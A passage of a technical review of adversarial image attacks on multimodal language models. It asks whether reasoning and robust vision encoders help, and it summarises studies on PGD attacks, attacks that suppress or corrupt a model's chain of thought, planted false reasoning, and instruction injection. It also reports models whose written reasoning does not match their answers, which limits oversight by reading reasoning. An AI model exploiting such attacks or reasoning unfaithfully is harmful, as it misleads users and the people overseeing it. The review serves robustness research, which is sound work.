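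In another condition, neither choice was correct. A person might see an aeroplane altered so that the classifiers would label it a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. People picked the attacker's category more often than chance, so the perturbation had pushed them towards that category as well as making the picture harder to see.

With unlimited time, people generally still recognise the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this may be due to feedback and sideways connections in the visual system, which have little time to work when a picture is brief and masked. They also suggest that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody can compute on today's classifiers because the brain is built too differently. If so, the human result would show only that this particular transfer attack fails.

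The evidence that more viewing time corrects the error is also limited. The researchers' claim about unlimited viewing rests on looking at the pictures and on a follow-up survey of 13 people about one image. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested it directly by giving 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. Participants were wrong on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls, which had the perturbation turned upside down, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. In the brief-viewing version, which covered three pairs of categories, the gap was between 4 and 9 points. Most people answered correctly when they had time, but the extra errors caused by the perturbation didn't clearly shrink. This comparison is rough because the two groups and their viewing conditions differed,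 and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that such a large perturbation may hide useful parts of the picture.

Their other experiments used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and left two altered versions of one picture on the screen until the person chose. For example, a person might be asked which of two nearly identical omelettes looked more like a cat. People chose the version the attacker had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even at 2/255. In one experiment at that budget, their choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network the researchers hadn't used to compute it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They could still clearly see what the picture showed.

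Even with unlimited time, people are therefore still influenced somewhat by the perturbation. They give the right answer anyway because the real object is a far stronger signal to them. In an undefended network, the perturbation can be the stronger signal, and reasoning longer about the same vectors doesn't change that unless the model finds a reason to discount the perturbation.

One result from the 2018 experiment bears more closely on reasoning about a fixed image. Everyone saw the pictures for the same fraction of a second, but some answers came faster than others. When neither choice was correct, the perturbation significantly influenced the fast answers but not the slow ones. People who took longer may have overcome a first impression without looking again. But it is at least as likely that people answered quickly when the perturbation had produced a convincing cat or dog and hesitated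 when it had not. Elsayed and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which speed reflects confidence.

When people look at a picture for longer, they have more time to think, but their eyes also move several times a second to bring different parts into sharp focus, and feedback within the visual system can revise how the brain represents the picture. A model writing a chain of thought about a single encoded image gets neither the new glances nor the feedback. Veerabadran and colleagues also mention richer experience, a wider range of visual tasks and a better grasp of three-dimensional scenes as possible reasons for human resistance. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* warns that it is hard to isolate one mechanism, such as feedback, when two systems differ in so many ways. If feedback and new glances do account for the human advantage, the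 closest equivalent would be a model that encodes the picture again as it reasons.

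## The view that reasoning helps only when perception is already partly robust

Longer reasoning stopped many text attacks on OpenAI's o1 models almost completely but did much less against adversarial images. To explain the difference, McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation protects a model to the extent that its training data resemble the parts of the attacked input. Instructions planted in a text are made of ordinary words, which appear in any language model's training data, whereas a perturbed picture is unlike anything in an ordinary vision encoder's training data. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning does little to protect a model with an ordinary encoder but can help one whose encoder already resists perturbations fairly well.

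### How the explanation works

McDonald and colleagues assume that reasoning protects a model only by helping it follow what they call a security specification, a rule that works against the attacker. The rule can be explicit, such as "Ignore the text between these tags", or implicit. For example, a model that has learned to name objects has in effect learned that tiny changes in pixel values don't matter.

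A model can apply a rule to a picture only if it represents the picture well enough. McDonald and colleagues argue that models with ordinary encoders lose the ability to follow instructions about attacked images, and that adversarial training restores it. A model trained this way has learned to handle perturbed objects and, separately, to follow instructions, so it may be able to follow a new instruction about a perturbed object. This ability is called compositional generalisation.

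The hypothesis predicts that robust models start ahead and that their lead grows as models use more computation. Equal gains for every model would refute it. It also predicts that less robust models benefit from extra computation when the perturbation is smaller, because the attacked image is closer to the ordinary images they were trained on.

A robust encoder keeps more information about the true picture in its output, which raises the limit that the data processing inequality puts on reasoning. The encoder also improves the answer a model gives without reasoning. A test of the hypothesis must therefore separate the encoder's contribution from that of reasoning.

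### Three versions of LLaVA

The main experiments compare three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a small open model. The original uses CLIP's vision encoder and has had no adversarial training.

The second version has an encoder made with FARE, a method that Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, designed to make an existing encoder robust cheaply. They start with a copy of the CLIP encoder and adjust its weights to minimise, over many pictures x,

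max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖².

Here φ is the encoder in training, φ_orig is the original encoder and z is a picture altered within the budget. At each step, an attack searches for the z whose vectors under φ differ most from the vectors φ_orig gives the clean picture, and the training then reduces that difference. This also keeps the vectors of clean pictures close to their original values, so the language model can use the new encoder without retraining. The method needs no labels and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. McDonald and colleagues used the version trained at 2/255.

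The third version, Delta2, was trained much more heavily. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder from scratch to match attacked pictures from the web with their captions. The encoder processed more than five billion pictures, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then trained the whole multimodal model to answer questions about pictures under an attack designed to make it predict the wrong next word. McDonald and colleagues used the version trained at 8/255.

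At a budget of 4/255, the three models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 across two captioning and two question-answering tests. However, the models differ in more than adversarial training, since Delta2's encoder is also a larger network trained on different pictures, partly with machine-written captions.

### Repeating an instruction during an attack

In the white-box test, the model had to give one word for the shape, colour or texture of an object, such as a football on grass. PGD altered the picture to make it answer wrongly, for example with "Cube". The protective instruction told the model to trust the accompanying text if the picture conflicted with it, and the text said a round football was in the grass. McDonald and colleagues included this sentence up to five times and counted the steps PGD needed to succeed, stopping at 100. The table gives averages over four pictures and three properties.

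| Model | Budget | No instruction | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |

The results broadly fit the hypothesis. The instruction helped Delta2 far more than the other two at the large budget, and FARE gained more at the small budget than at the large one. But most of Delta2's gain came from the first copy of the instruction. The four extra copies added about 12 steps, and the two averages have standard errors of 8 to 10 steps, so the evidence that more repetition helps is weak.

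Some of the effect may also come from the longer prompt. In a smaller control experiment on one picture, adding random text instead of the instruction raised the number of attack steps needed against Delta2 from 15.5 to 37.5 with two blocks of text and to 27.5 with five. The real instruction generally helped more, but the control covered only one attack, run twice.

The protective sentence reveals the right answer, and the model has been told to prefer it to the picture. A model that obeys can therefore answer correctly without recognising the ball. The test shows that Delta2 can still follow a written instruction when the picture is under attack, which is one step in the proposed mechanism, but not that it can work out what an attacked picture contains.

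The large budget lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to a quarter of the full range. The successful attacks on Delta2 visibly reshaped the ball into something like a cube, and with the instruction in place, the attacker had to make the cube more convincing. A person might also call some of these images cubes, so the model's answer may not be a mistake.

Repeating a sentence isn't reasoning either. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating the prompt improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests on ordinary tasks and never significantly reduced it. Repetition lets a model use the later words of a prompt when it processes the early ones, which takes no deliberation. McDonald and colleagues call their method naive and say they used it because Delta2, the most robust multimodal model they knew of, isn't a reasoning model.

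Another white-box test used the photograph of baseball players with an insult written across it. The researchers told each model not to let text in the picture influence it, and began its answer with a correct description of the players. After 300 attack steps, the attacker's loss on Delta2 was 21.1 with the instruction, compared with 12.4 without it, so the model was less likely to repeat the insult. The instruction hardly changed the loss on FARE, and the attack on the original LLaVA succeeded.

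This benefit depended on the prepared opening. Without it, the instruction made no model more robust, and with random words in its place, Delta2's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. The attack was far from working on Delta2 even without the instruction, so the extra protection made no practical difference here.

### Attack-Bard with and without a chain of thought

A second set of experiments used real chains of thought and tests more directly whether reasoning corrects a misread image. The models chose a label for each of the 200 Attack-Bard images, either at once or after writing a detailed description, with up to 500 tokens in all. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels. Two much larger open models without robust encoders, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, chose from 1,000. In each cell below, the first figure is without a chain of thought and the second is with one. The last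 column, which this report adds, is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack.

| Model | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% / 82.0% | 38.0% / 44.5% | 31.5 / 37.5 |
| FARE | 61.5% / 71.0% | 56.0% / 65.5% | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0% / 72.5% | 62.0% / 73.0% | 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% / 67.5% | 13.0% / 18.0% | 44.0 / 49.5 |
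| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% / 68.5% | 27.0% / 27.5% | 36.5 / 41.0 |

McDonald and colleagues point out that only FARE and Delta2, the two models with robust encoders, improved significantly on attacked pictures. They used a threshold of p < 0.01. At the more usual 0.05, the gains of LLaVA (p = 0.042) and Qwen (p = 0.013) would also count, leaving Llama as the only model without a significant gain.

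A significant gain in one model and a non-significant gain in another also do not show that the two gains differ. Delta2 gained 11 points on attacked pictures and LLaVA gained 6.5, a difference of 4.5 points, or nine pictures out of 200. The published p-values imply a margin of error on that difference of about ten points either way.

Comparing each model's gain on attacked pictures with its gain on clean ones gives the hypothesis better support. In the three models with ordinary encoders, the chain of thought added 4.5 to 6 points less on attacked pictures than on clean ones, while in FARE and Delta2 it added about as much on both. These three undefended models vary widely in size, so their shared pattern is probably not a coincidence, and it suggests that a larger language model doesn't make up for a weak encoder. However, the average difference between the two groups, about 5.6 points,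 is smaller than its margin of error of roughly 8.

Even if the pattern is real, the last column of the table shows that the chain of thought didn't noticeably reduce the damage from the attack in any of the five models. Without a chain of thought, Delta2 was right on 62% of both clean and attacked pictures, so there was no overall damage for reasoning to repair. Reasoning raised its accuracy by almost the same amount on both, 11 points on attacked pictures and 10.5 on clean ones. The attack lowered FARE's accuracy by 5.5 points with or without a chain of thought.

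The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis. A robust encoder lets a model keep the ordinary benefits of reasoning on adversarial images, but the robustness seems to come from the encoder. Evidence that reasoning adds to that robustness would have to include images that Delta2 misidentifies when it answers immediately but recognises after reasoning.

Attack-Bard contains few such pictures, because its images were computed on other networks. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks computed on LLaVA with its ordinary encoder did no visible harm to the version with a FARE encoder. On a standard captioning metric, which can exceed 100, captions of the attacked pictures scored 3.1 with the ordinary encoder and 115.5 with FARE, about the same as FARE's score on clean pictures.

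McDonald and colleagues also assigned perception and reasoning to different models. Each LLaVA model described the attacked pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose a label from the description alone, with a low or a high reasoning budget. One picture showed an American coot, a black water bird. The original LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both budgets. Delta2 described it as a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank" at the low budget and the correct label, "American coot", at the high one.

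Across the whole set, more reasoning by Claude didn't improve accuracy when the descriptions came from the original LLaVA. This is a particularly hard version of the problem, because Claude had only a short description to work with and no image vectors.

### A reasoning model with a retrained encoder

The cleanest comparison in the study uses InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, the open reasoning model from the weevil example. McDonald and colleagues retrained its encoder with a version of FARE on one machine with four GPUs and left the language model unchanged. They tested the original and retrained models on Attack-Bard with up to several thousand reasoning tokens per picture and averaged the results over 30 runs.

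On attacked pictures, longer reasoning helped the original version little but significantly helped the version with the retrained encoder. The two models share a language model and the same reasoning training, so the difference must come from the encoder. However, the published curves for longer reasoning cover only attacked pictures. As with Delta2, some or all of the gain could be the ordinary benefit of reasoning, which the retrained encoder restored.

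The researchers also retrained the encoder with several attack budgets, and the results complicate the idea that the most robust models gain most. With encoders trained on a small budget, the model was more accurate on attacked pictures when it reasoned for a single token, but its accuracy rose less with longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the gains that reasoning could have brought. These encoders had also lost more accuracy on clean pictures. The versions that kept their clean accuracy all improved with longer reasoning, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the encoder processes pictures in general as well as how well it resists attack.

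### Tests by other teams

The closest independent test, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), found a similar pattern with four changes to the prompt, none of which made the model reason for longer. Two warned the model that the image might have been altered or certainly had been, and two only added random characters or an unrelated sentence. Under a strong white-box attack at 8/255, these changes barely helped LLaVA with its ordinary encoder but added some protection to versions with robust encoders. Understanding a warning can't explain all of this gain, because two of the changes contained no warning.

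Training experiments more strongly support the idea that perception has to be made robust first. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's language model on adversarial images while leaving its ordinary encoder unchanged. Average accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack remained at zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues had also tried adversarial instruction training with an ordinary CLIP encoder, and the model collapsed.

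The same training worked when the encoder was already robust, raising accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% in tests by Malik and colleagues. The encoder stayed fixed, so the improvement came from the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder. Language models can apparently learn to make better use of slightly disturbed image vectors, though this one learned to do so in training, not by reasoning about a particular picture.

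Other results go against the hypothesis in its broadest form, which covers every defence that uses extra computation at query time. Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked pictures before encoding them. This raised the ordinary LLaVA's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models, which themselves gained only a little. The noise also raised the similarity between the ordinary encoder's vectors for the attacked and clean versions of a picture from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. In the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95.

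The attacker in this test knew that the model would add noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say the protection doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attacks. Still, the weakest encoder benefited most, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

*T-VSS* (2026) describes another such defence, which directly corrects the encoder's vectors for each picture. It gave an ordinary CLIP encoder 41.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 40.2% from FARE training. In a separate test, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained encoder by 9.7 points.

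Noise and vector correction both change what the language model receives. The hypothesis is more plausible if it covers only defences that leave this input unchanged, such as a chain of thought.

### What a robust encoder costs

Delta2 and FARE are both less accurate than the original LLaVA on clean pictures. Without a chain of thought, LLaVA got 69.5% of the clean Attack-Bard pictures right, compared with 62.0% for Delta2 and 61.5% for FARE. A chain of thought raised LLaVA to 82.0% and Delta2 to 72.5%, so it didn't close the gap between them.

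Whether Delta2's robustness justifies its lower accuracy on clean pictures depends on how often attacks happen. With a chain of thought, LLaVA is 9.5 points better on clean pictures and Delta2 is 28.5 points better on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, Delta2 is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than 9.5 / (9.5 + 28.5), or 25%, of all the pictures. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about one picture in 300. An attack rate above 25% would be very unusual, but a rate above one in 300 is conceivable for a system that checks identity documents or filters banned images.

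The loss of accuracy also depends on how the developers make the encoder. Accuracy falls most on questions about text in pictures. FARE training at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's accuracy on these questions from 37.1% to 27.6%, and training at 2/255 lowered it to 31.9%. Delta2's new encoder did much better. Before the second stage of training, the model scored 45.1%, compared with 46.1% for the ordinary LLaVA in the same test. The second stage, at 8/255, lowered its score to 38.9%. Since the new encoder is larger than the one it replaced, an ordinary encoder of the same size might have scored above 46.1%, which would make the true loss greater.

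Malik and colleagues removed the difference in size by using a robust encoder as large as the ordinary one, trained on attacked pictures and captions from the web. Average accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 51.9%, while accuracy under the strong attack rose from zero to 25.9%. This is a much better trade-off than the Attack-Bard figures suggest, but a model with an accuracy of about a quarter under attack is still far from secure.

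Leading AI companies could probably afford the extra computation, since they would need it mainly for the encoder. A loss of two or three points on ordinary pictures may be harder to accept, because customers compare models on ordinary tasks and rarely see an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues write that most users won't give up ordinary performance for robustness. McDonald and colleagues suggest adversarial training mainly for security applications.

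Researchers are still trying to reduce the accuracy that models lose when their encoders are trained to resist attacks. *ADPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean pictures and reject the outputs that attacks produce. In a comparison by Malik and colleagues, ADPO beat FARE on both clean and attacked pictures but was about as limited under strong attacks. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines FARE with an older method that uses labelled pictures, and reports better results than either. It tests its encoders in LLaVA, as Malik and colleagues did, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a current commercial model would lose.

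## The view that reasoning adds weaknesses of its own

Some researchers argue that reasoning can leave a model more exposed to adversarial images. Each step in a chain of thought gives the model a chance to notice a mistake, but it is also another place where an error can enter or grow, or where an attacker can cause one. A long chain of thought may also draw the model's attention away from the picture.

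How dangerous the extra steps are depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose every token carries the same small chance p of a serious error. The chance of at least one such error in L tokens is then

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, the formula gives a risk of about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Longer reasoning is riskier if a single bad token can do damage, for example when an agent sends a command or a robot's reasoning module starts a movement before the model has finished reasoning. If only the final answer matters, the model can still correct itself, so the formula overstates the risk.

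### Attention to the picture

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five tests of perception, the reasoning models more often described things that weren't in the picture. They also gave less weight to the image's vectors and more to the words of the instruction. Models that had learned from example chains of thought before reinforcement learning did worse than those trained by reinforcement learning alone.

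This comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the extra training. Another of their experiments comes closer because it changed only how long the same model reasoned. The team found the direction in the model's internal vectors that distinguishes long chains of reasoning from short ones, and pushed the vectors along it. As the chains grew from nothing to about 300 tokens, accuracy on perception tests typically rose and then fell, but longer chains improved accuracy on mathematical questions about pictures. Accuracy also dropped when the model did no reasoning, so the results favour a moderate amount of reasoning over none.

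Some reasoning steps are riskier than others. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* traces invented details mainly to associative steps. A survey, *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), describes a way to counter fading attention by carrying image information into later stages of the reasoning. The risk also depends on the task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, and the researchers had to design special tasks to find cases where longer reasoning did harm.

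None of these studies used adversarial images. Their results make it plausible that a long chain of reasoning would stop a model from checking the image again, but checking again may not help if an attacker has altered the image.

### An early attack on chains of thought

In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran white-box attacks on small open models with and without a chain of thought. The models answered multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, which requires common sense about photographs, and ScienceQA, which covers school science. The attacks used PGD for up to 200 steps with a budget of 16/255.

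One attack was designed to change only the answer letter, and another to change the written reasoning as well. A third targeted the reasoning step and made the model answer without reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. The table gives accuracy but omits the second attack.

| Model and questions | No reasoning, no attack | No reasoning, answer attacked | Reasoning, answer attacked | Reasoning, reasoning step attacked |
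|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 61.4% | 0.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| MiniGPT4-7B, ScienceQA | 66.3% | 1.2% | 31.5% | 11.2% |
| MiniGPT4-13B, A-OKVQA | 42.7% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| MiniGPT4-13B, ScienceQA | 63.6% | 13.8% | 33.8% | 30.9% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.8% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.6% | 3.7% | 34.7% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 92.2% | 0.7% | 36.2% | 12.0% |
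| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 83.2% | 1.1% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

On average, the models got 3% of the attacked questions right without reasoning and 30% with it. When the attack targeted the reasoning step, the average fell to 14%, so the attack removed a little over half of the benefit. Accuracy was still higher in every row than for the same model without reasoning, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a model worse.

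Wang and colleagues used only questions that each model had answered correctly with a chain of thought, which favors reasoning because clean accuracy with reasoning is 100% by design. Without reasoning, OpenFlamingo got only 35% of the same photograph questions right before any attack. Under attack, it kept about a tenth of its clean accuracy without reasoning and 11% with it, so the apparent benefit of reasoning almost disappears by this measure. LLaVA still benefited, keeping less than 1% of its clean accuracy on these questions without reasoning and 36% with it.

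Some of the remaining benefit may come from weaknesses in the attack. Generating a full chain of thought at every attack step would have taken too long, so the team computed each gradient using text the model had written earlier, which they regenerated every ten steps. As a result, the attack was often optimising against text that the model would no longer write.

The results at different budgets also suggest that the attack did not find the most effective adversarial images. On ScienceQA, MiniGPT4-7B with reasoning had 25.6% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 31.5% at 16/255. Accuracy should not rise with the budget, because an attacker with the larger budget can always use an image made under the smaller one. Athalye and colleagues described this as one of the warning signs.

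Reasoning gave almost no protection when the task was to recognise an object. Wang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from ImageNet with 4, 8 or 16 possible classes. Under the attack on the answer, accuracy was zero without reasoning and between 1% and 4% with it. They suggest that the chain of thought may not be essential to such simple tasks. Similarly, thinking mode had a small effect when Yuan and colleagues asked commercial models to describe attacked pictures.

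The written reasoning usually reflected the misreading. When the attack that targeted only the answer succeeded, the reasoning also changed in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, a model took a panda's black eye patches for sunglasses and concluded that the animal was a monkey. In another, where the attack also targeted the reasoning, the model still recognised the panda but wrote other false statements that led it to a wrong answer. The second example is the kind of failure this view predicts, because the error came from the reasoning and not from misidentifying the main object.

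Attacks that make a model skip its reasoning may be less of a threat to current models. Wang and colleagues had to ask for a chain of thought in the prompt. Developers now train models to reason and can force them to write a minimum number of tokens, as McDonald and colleagues did. Rejecting answers that come without reasoning is a poor defence, because models often answer easy questions directly, so the check would reject many legitimate answers. Forcing a model to reason does not protect it against an attack that changes the conclusion of the reasoning.

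### When the model crops the picture

In visual chain of thought, the model also has to decide where to look. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested a design that draws a box around the most relevant part of the picture, crops it, and encodes the crop together with the whole picture. They ran two small open models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, with and without this step on four sets of questions about birds, scanned receipts, documents and photographs containing text.

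The team altered the pictures in 12 ways. Eight were ordinary kinds of damage: three kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, pixelation, warping and reduced contrast. The other four were white-box attacks on the vision encoder: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but without a random starting point, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small change without a fixed limit on its size. With two models and four sets of questions, this made 96 comparisons.

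Xu and colleagues measured fragility by the share of clean accuracy that a model loses:

relative loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered pictures) / clean accuracy

The loss in accuracy averaged 26.3% with visual chain of thought and 18.6% without it, and was larger with it in 70 of the 96 comparisons. But accuracy on the altered pictures was also higher with visual chain of thought in 79 of the 96. The VisCoT model's results on photographs containing text, under the BIM attack, show how both can be true.

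| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without visual chain of thought | 56% | 37% | 19 | 33.9% |
| With visual chain of thought | 68% | 41% | 27 | 39.7% |

Cropping added 12 points on clean pictures but only four under attack. The model that crops therefore loses eight more points to the attack than the model that doesn't, though it still scores higher.

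The pattern also holds when only the four adversarial attacks are counted. Relative loss averaged about 43% with visual chain of thought and between 36% and 38% without it (the published accuracies and losses disagree in a few cells). Visual chain of thought had the higher accuracy in 25 of these 32 comparisons and tied in three. Some of these wins matter little in practice. On receipts, the Carlini and Wagner attack cut the VisCoT model's accuracy from 34.8% to 2.0% with cropping and from 10.0% to 0.4% without it, and both results are too low to be useful for reading receipts.

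Xu and colleagues think the boxes cause the loss of accuracy. They compared each box with the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union. The more an alteration spoiled the boxes, the more accuracy the model lost. This could happen because the model crops the wrong part of the picture and then reasons about it. It could also happen if strong alterations spoiled the boxes and the answers separately, so the correlation doesn't settle the cause. The attacks in these tests didn't target the crop, and one that did might do more damage.

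Small samples make individual results unreliable. In several comparisons, damaging the pictures appeared to improve accuracy. Without visual chain of thought, LLaVA's accuracy on birds rose from 58% to 66% when the team added zoom blur. Its accuracy on receipts rose from 9% to 17% when they warped the pictures, which counts as a relative loss of −88.9%. Every accuracy on the bird questions is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that there were only 50 questions. An accuracy near 60% on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven points. On the receipts, each point of accuracy changes the relative loss by 11 points because LLaVA started at only 9%. Most of these improvements occurred without visual chain of thought, so they lower the average loss for that method and may exaggerate its advantage over visual chain of thought.

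### False statements in the prompt and in the reasoning

An adversarial image can lead a model to begin its reasoning with a false description. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied what happens after such a start, though they changed only the text, not the pictures. In one test, they put a false caption before the question, such as a statement that a picture shows five chairs. In another, they wrote the first sentences of the model's reasoning, with the same kind of false claim, and let the model continue. Most of the questions were about counting and where objects are.

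Both changes substantially lowered the accuracy of five open models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Adding the caption "This is an image." hardly changed accuracy, and a true caption raised it, so the falsehood caused the drop rather than the extra text. The models also seemed poor at recognizing their own uncertainty. When the team offered "I'm not sure" as an extra option, the models chose it in only 0.3% to 10% of cases with a false caption, depending on the model.

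Planted reasoning did more damage than a false caption in some models but not in others. Zhao and colleagues asked models to draw a box around a described object and falsely told them which side of the picture it was on. They scored the boxes by intersection over union.

| Model | Relative loss, false caption | Relative loss, planted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (no reasoning training) | 6% | not tested |
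| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

Developers trained the last four models from the first, and none of the four resisted the false caption better than the first did. Their resistance varied widely, which suggests that how a model is trained matters more than whether it reasons.

Reasoning made surprisingly little difference to the models' accuracy on these tasks. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed it with an uninformative sentence, accuracy typically changed by a point or two, rising about as often as it fell. In such cases, reasoning gives an attacker something to exploit while doing little to improve accuracy. The models did sometimes recover from planted claims. After one such claim that a boat was far from some potted plants, Vision-R1 identified a contradiction and correctly answered that they were next to each other.

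A model's answer can also contradict its reasoning. When SpaceR was given planted reasoning that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture, it argued in its own words that they were there, then gave the correct answer, "bottom right". Another model argued that there was one curtain in a room, then chose the option for two. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reasoning before it, and human annotators agreed with its judgment in 91.8% of 600 cases. The models whose accuracy fell least under planted reasoning were also the most inconsistent. They stayed accurate partly because their answers didn't depend on the reasoning they had written.

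This makes it less likely that a person or a second model could catch a misread image by reading the chain of thought, since a false description may come before a correct answer and a sensible one before a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning and found that accuracy rose while agreement between reasoning and answer generally fell. Mixing true and false captions into the training made the models much better at ignoring false captions but helped less against planted reasoning, perhaps because models learn to continue whatever reasoning they have begun.

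Four commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy, and their answers matched their reasoning more often. Their test was easier, though. Outsiders can't write the start of a commercial model's reasoning, so these models were only instructed to continue from false reasoning. They still made related mistakes. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the picture fit a false caption.

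In all these tests, the encoder's vectors still represented the true picture, so a model could find the error by going back to them. An adversarial image removes or reduces that opportunity. If models often follow a false sentence that the picture contradicts, they will probably follow one more often when the picture seems to confirm it. But none of these tests introduced the false sentence by altering an image, so they can't show how often an adversarial image would lead a model to reason from one.

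### Reasoning that an attacker can read or trigger

The most striking evidence that longer reasoning does harm comes from experiments with text. Wu and colleagues had found that open models resist planted instructions better when they reason for longer. They then scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, and counted a model as failing if the malicious content appeared anywhere in its reasoning. On this measure, the robustness of one model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

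The direction of this result was nearly inevitable, because if any appearance of the content counts as a failure, writing more can never undo one. This follows from the formula at the start of this section, and Wu and colleagues make the same argument. They add that the danger depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who plants an instruction usually cares only about the final output, while one trying to extract a password needs to see it only once, in either the reasoning or the answer.

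Tool use during reasoning is more relevant to adversarial images, because a model that misreads a picture could act on the mistake before correcting it. Wu and colleagues simulated tool use by letting text models call other programs while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% with a budget of 8,000. None of these tests included a picture.

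### Relative loss or accuracy under attack

Defenders of visual chain of thought can reply that users care about how often a model is right, not how much accuracy it loses under attack. This is a good reply when the question is which system to use. As with robust encoders, the choice can depend on the share of pictures that attackers have altered. But the VisCoT model is more accurate with visual chain of thought whatever that share is, scoring 68% rather than 56% on unaltered pictures and 41% rather than 37% on pictures altered by the BIM attack. Its larger relative loss under this attack is therefore no reason to switch visual chain of thought off.

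The choice is harder when the method that is more accurate on unaltered images is less accurate under attack. On the same questions, FGSM cut LLaVA's accuracy from 61.6% to 37% with visual chain of thought and from 52% to 39% without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that visual chain of thought is more accurate overall unless attackers have altered more than 83% of the images. Accuracy under attack matters most in systems such as those that detect forged receipts, because forgers decide which images to alter.

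Relative loss is more useful for finding out how reasoning changes the effect of an attack, because it adjusts for the fact that a model with higher clean accuracy has more to lose. In the Attack-Bard tests by McDonald and colleagues, LLaVA lost 45% of its clean accuracy under attack without a chain of thought and 46% with one, so the chain of thought made almost no difference. Measured in percentage points, the losses were 31.5 and 37.5, which makes the model look more fragile with a chain of thought. Developers can also use relative loss to decide how far to discount a clean test score if the model is going to face attacks.

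The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. With a false caption, SpaceR's boxes lost 0.27 of overlap and Video-R1's lost 0.23, but the relative loss was 39% for SpaceR and 52% for Video-R1, whose boxes were worse to begin with. Relative loss becomes unstable when clean accuracy is very low, as with the receipts, and it understates the damage on multiple-choice questions. A model that falls from 60% to 25% on four-option questions has a relative loss of 58%, although it now does no better than guessing.

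## Whether looking at the image again gives independent evidence

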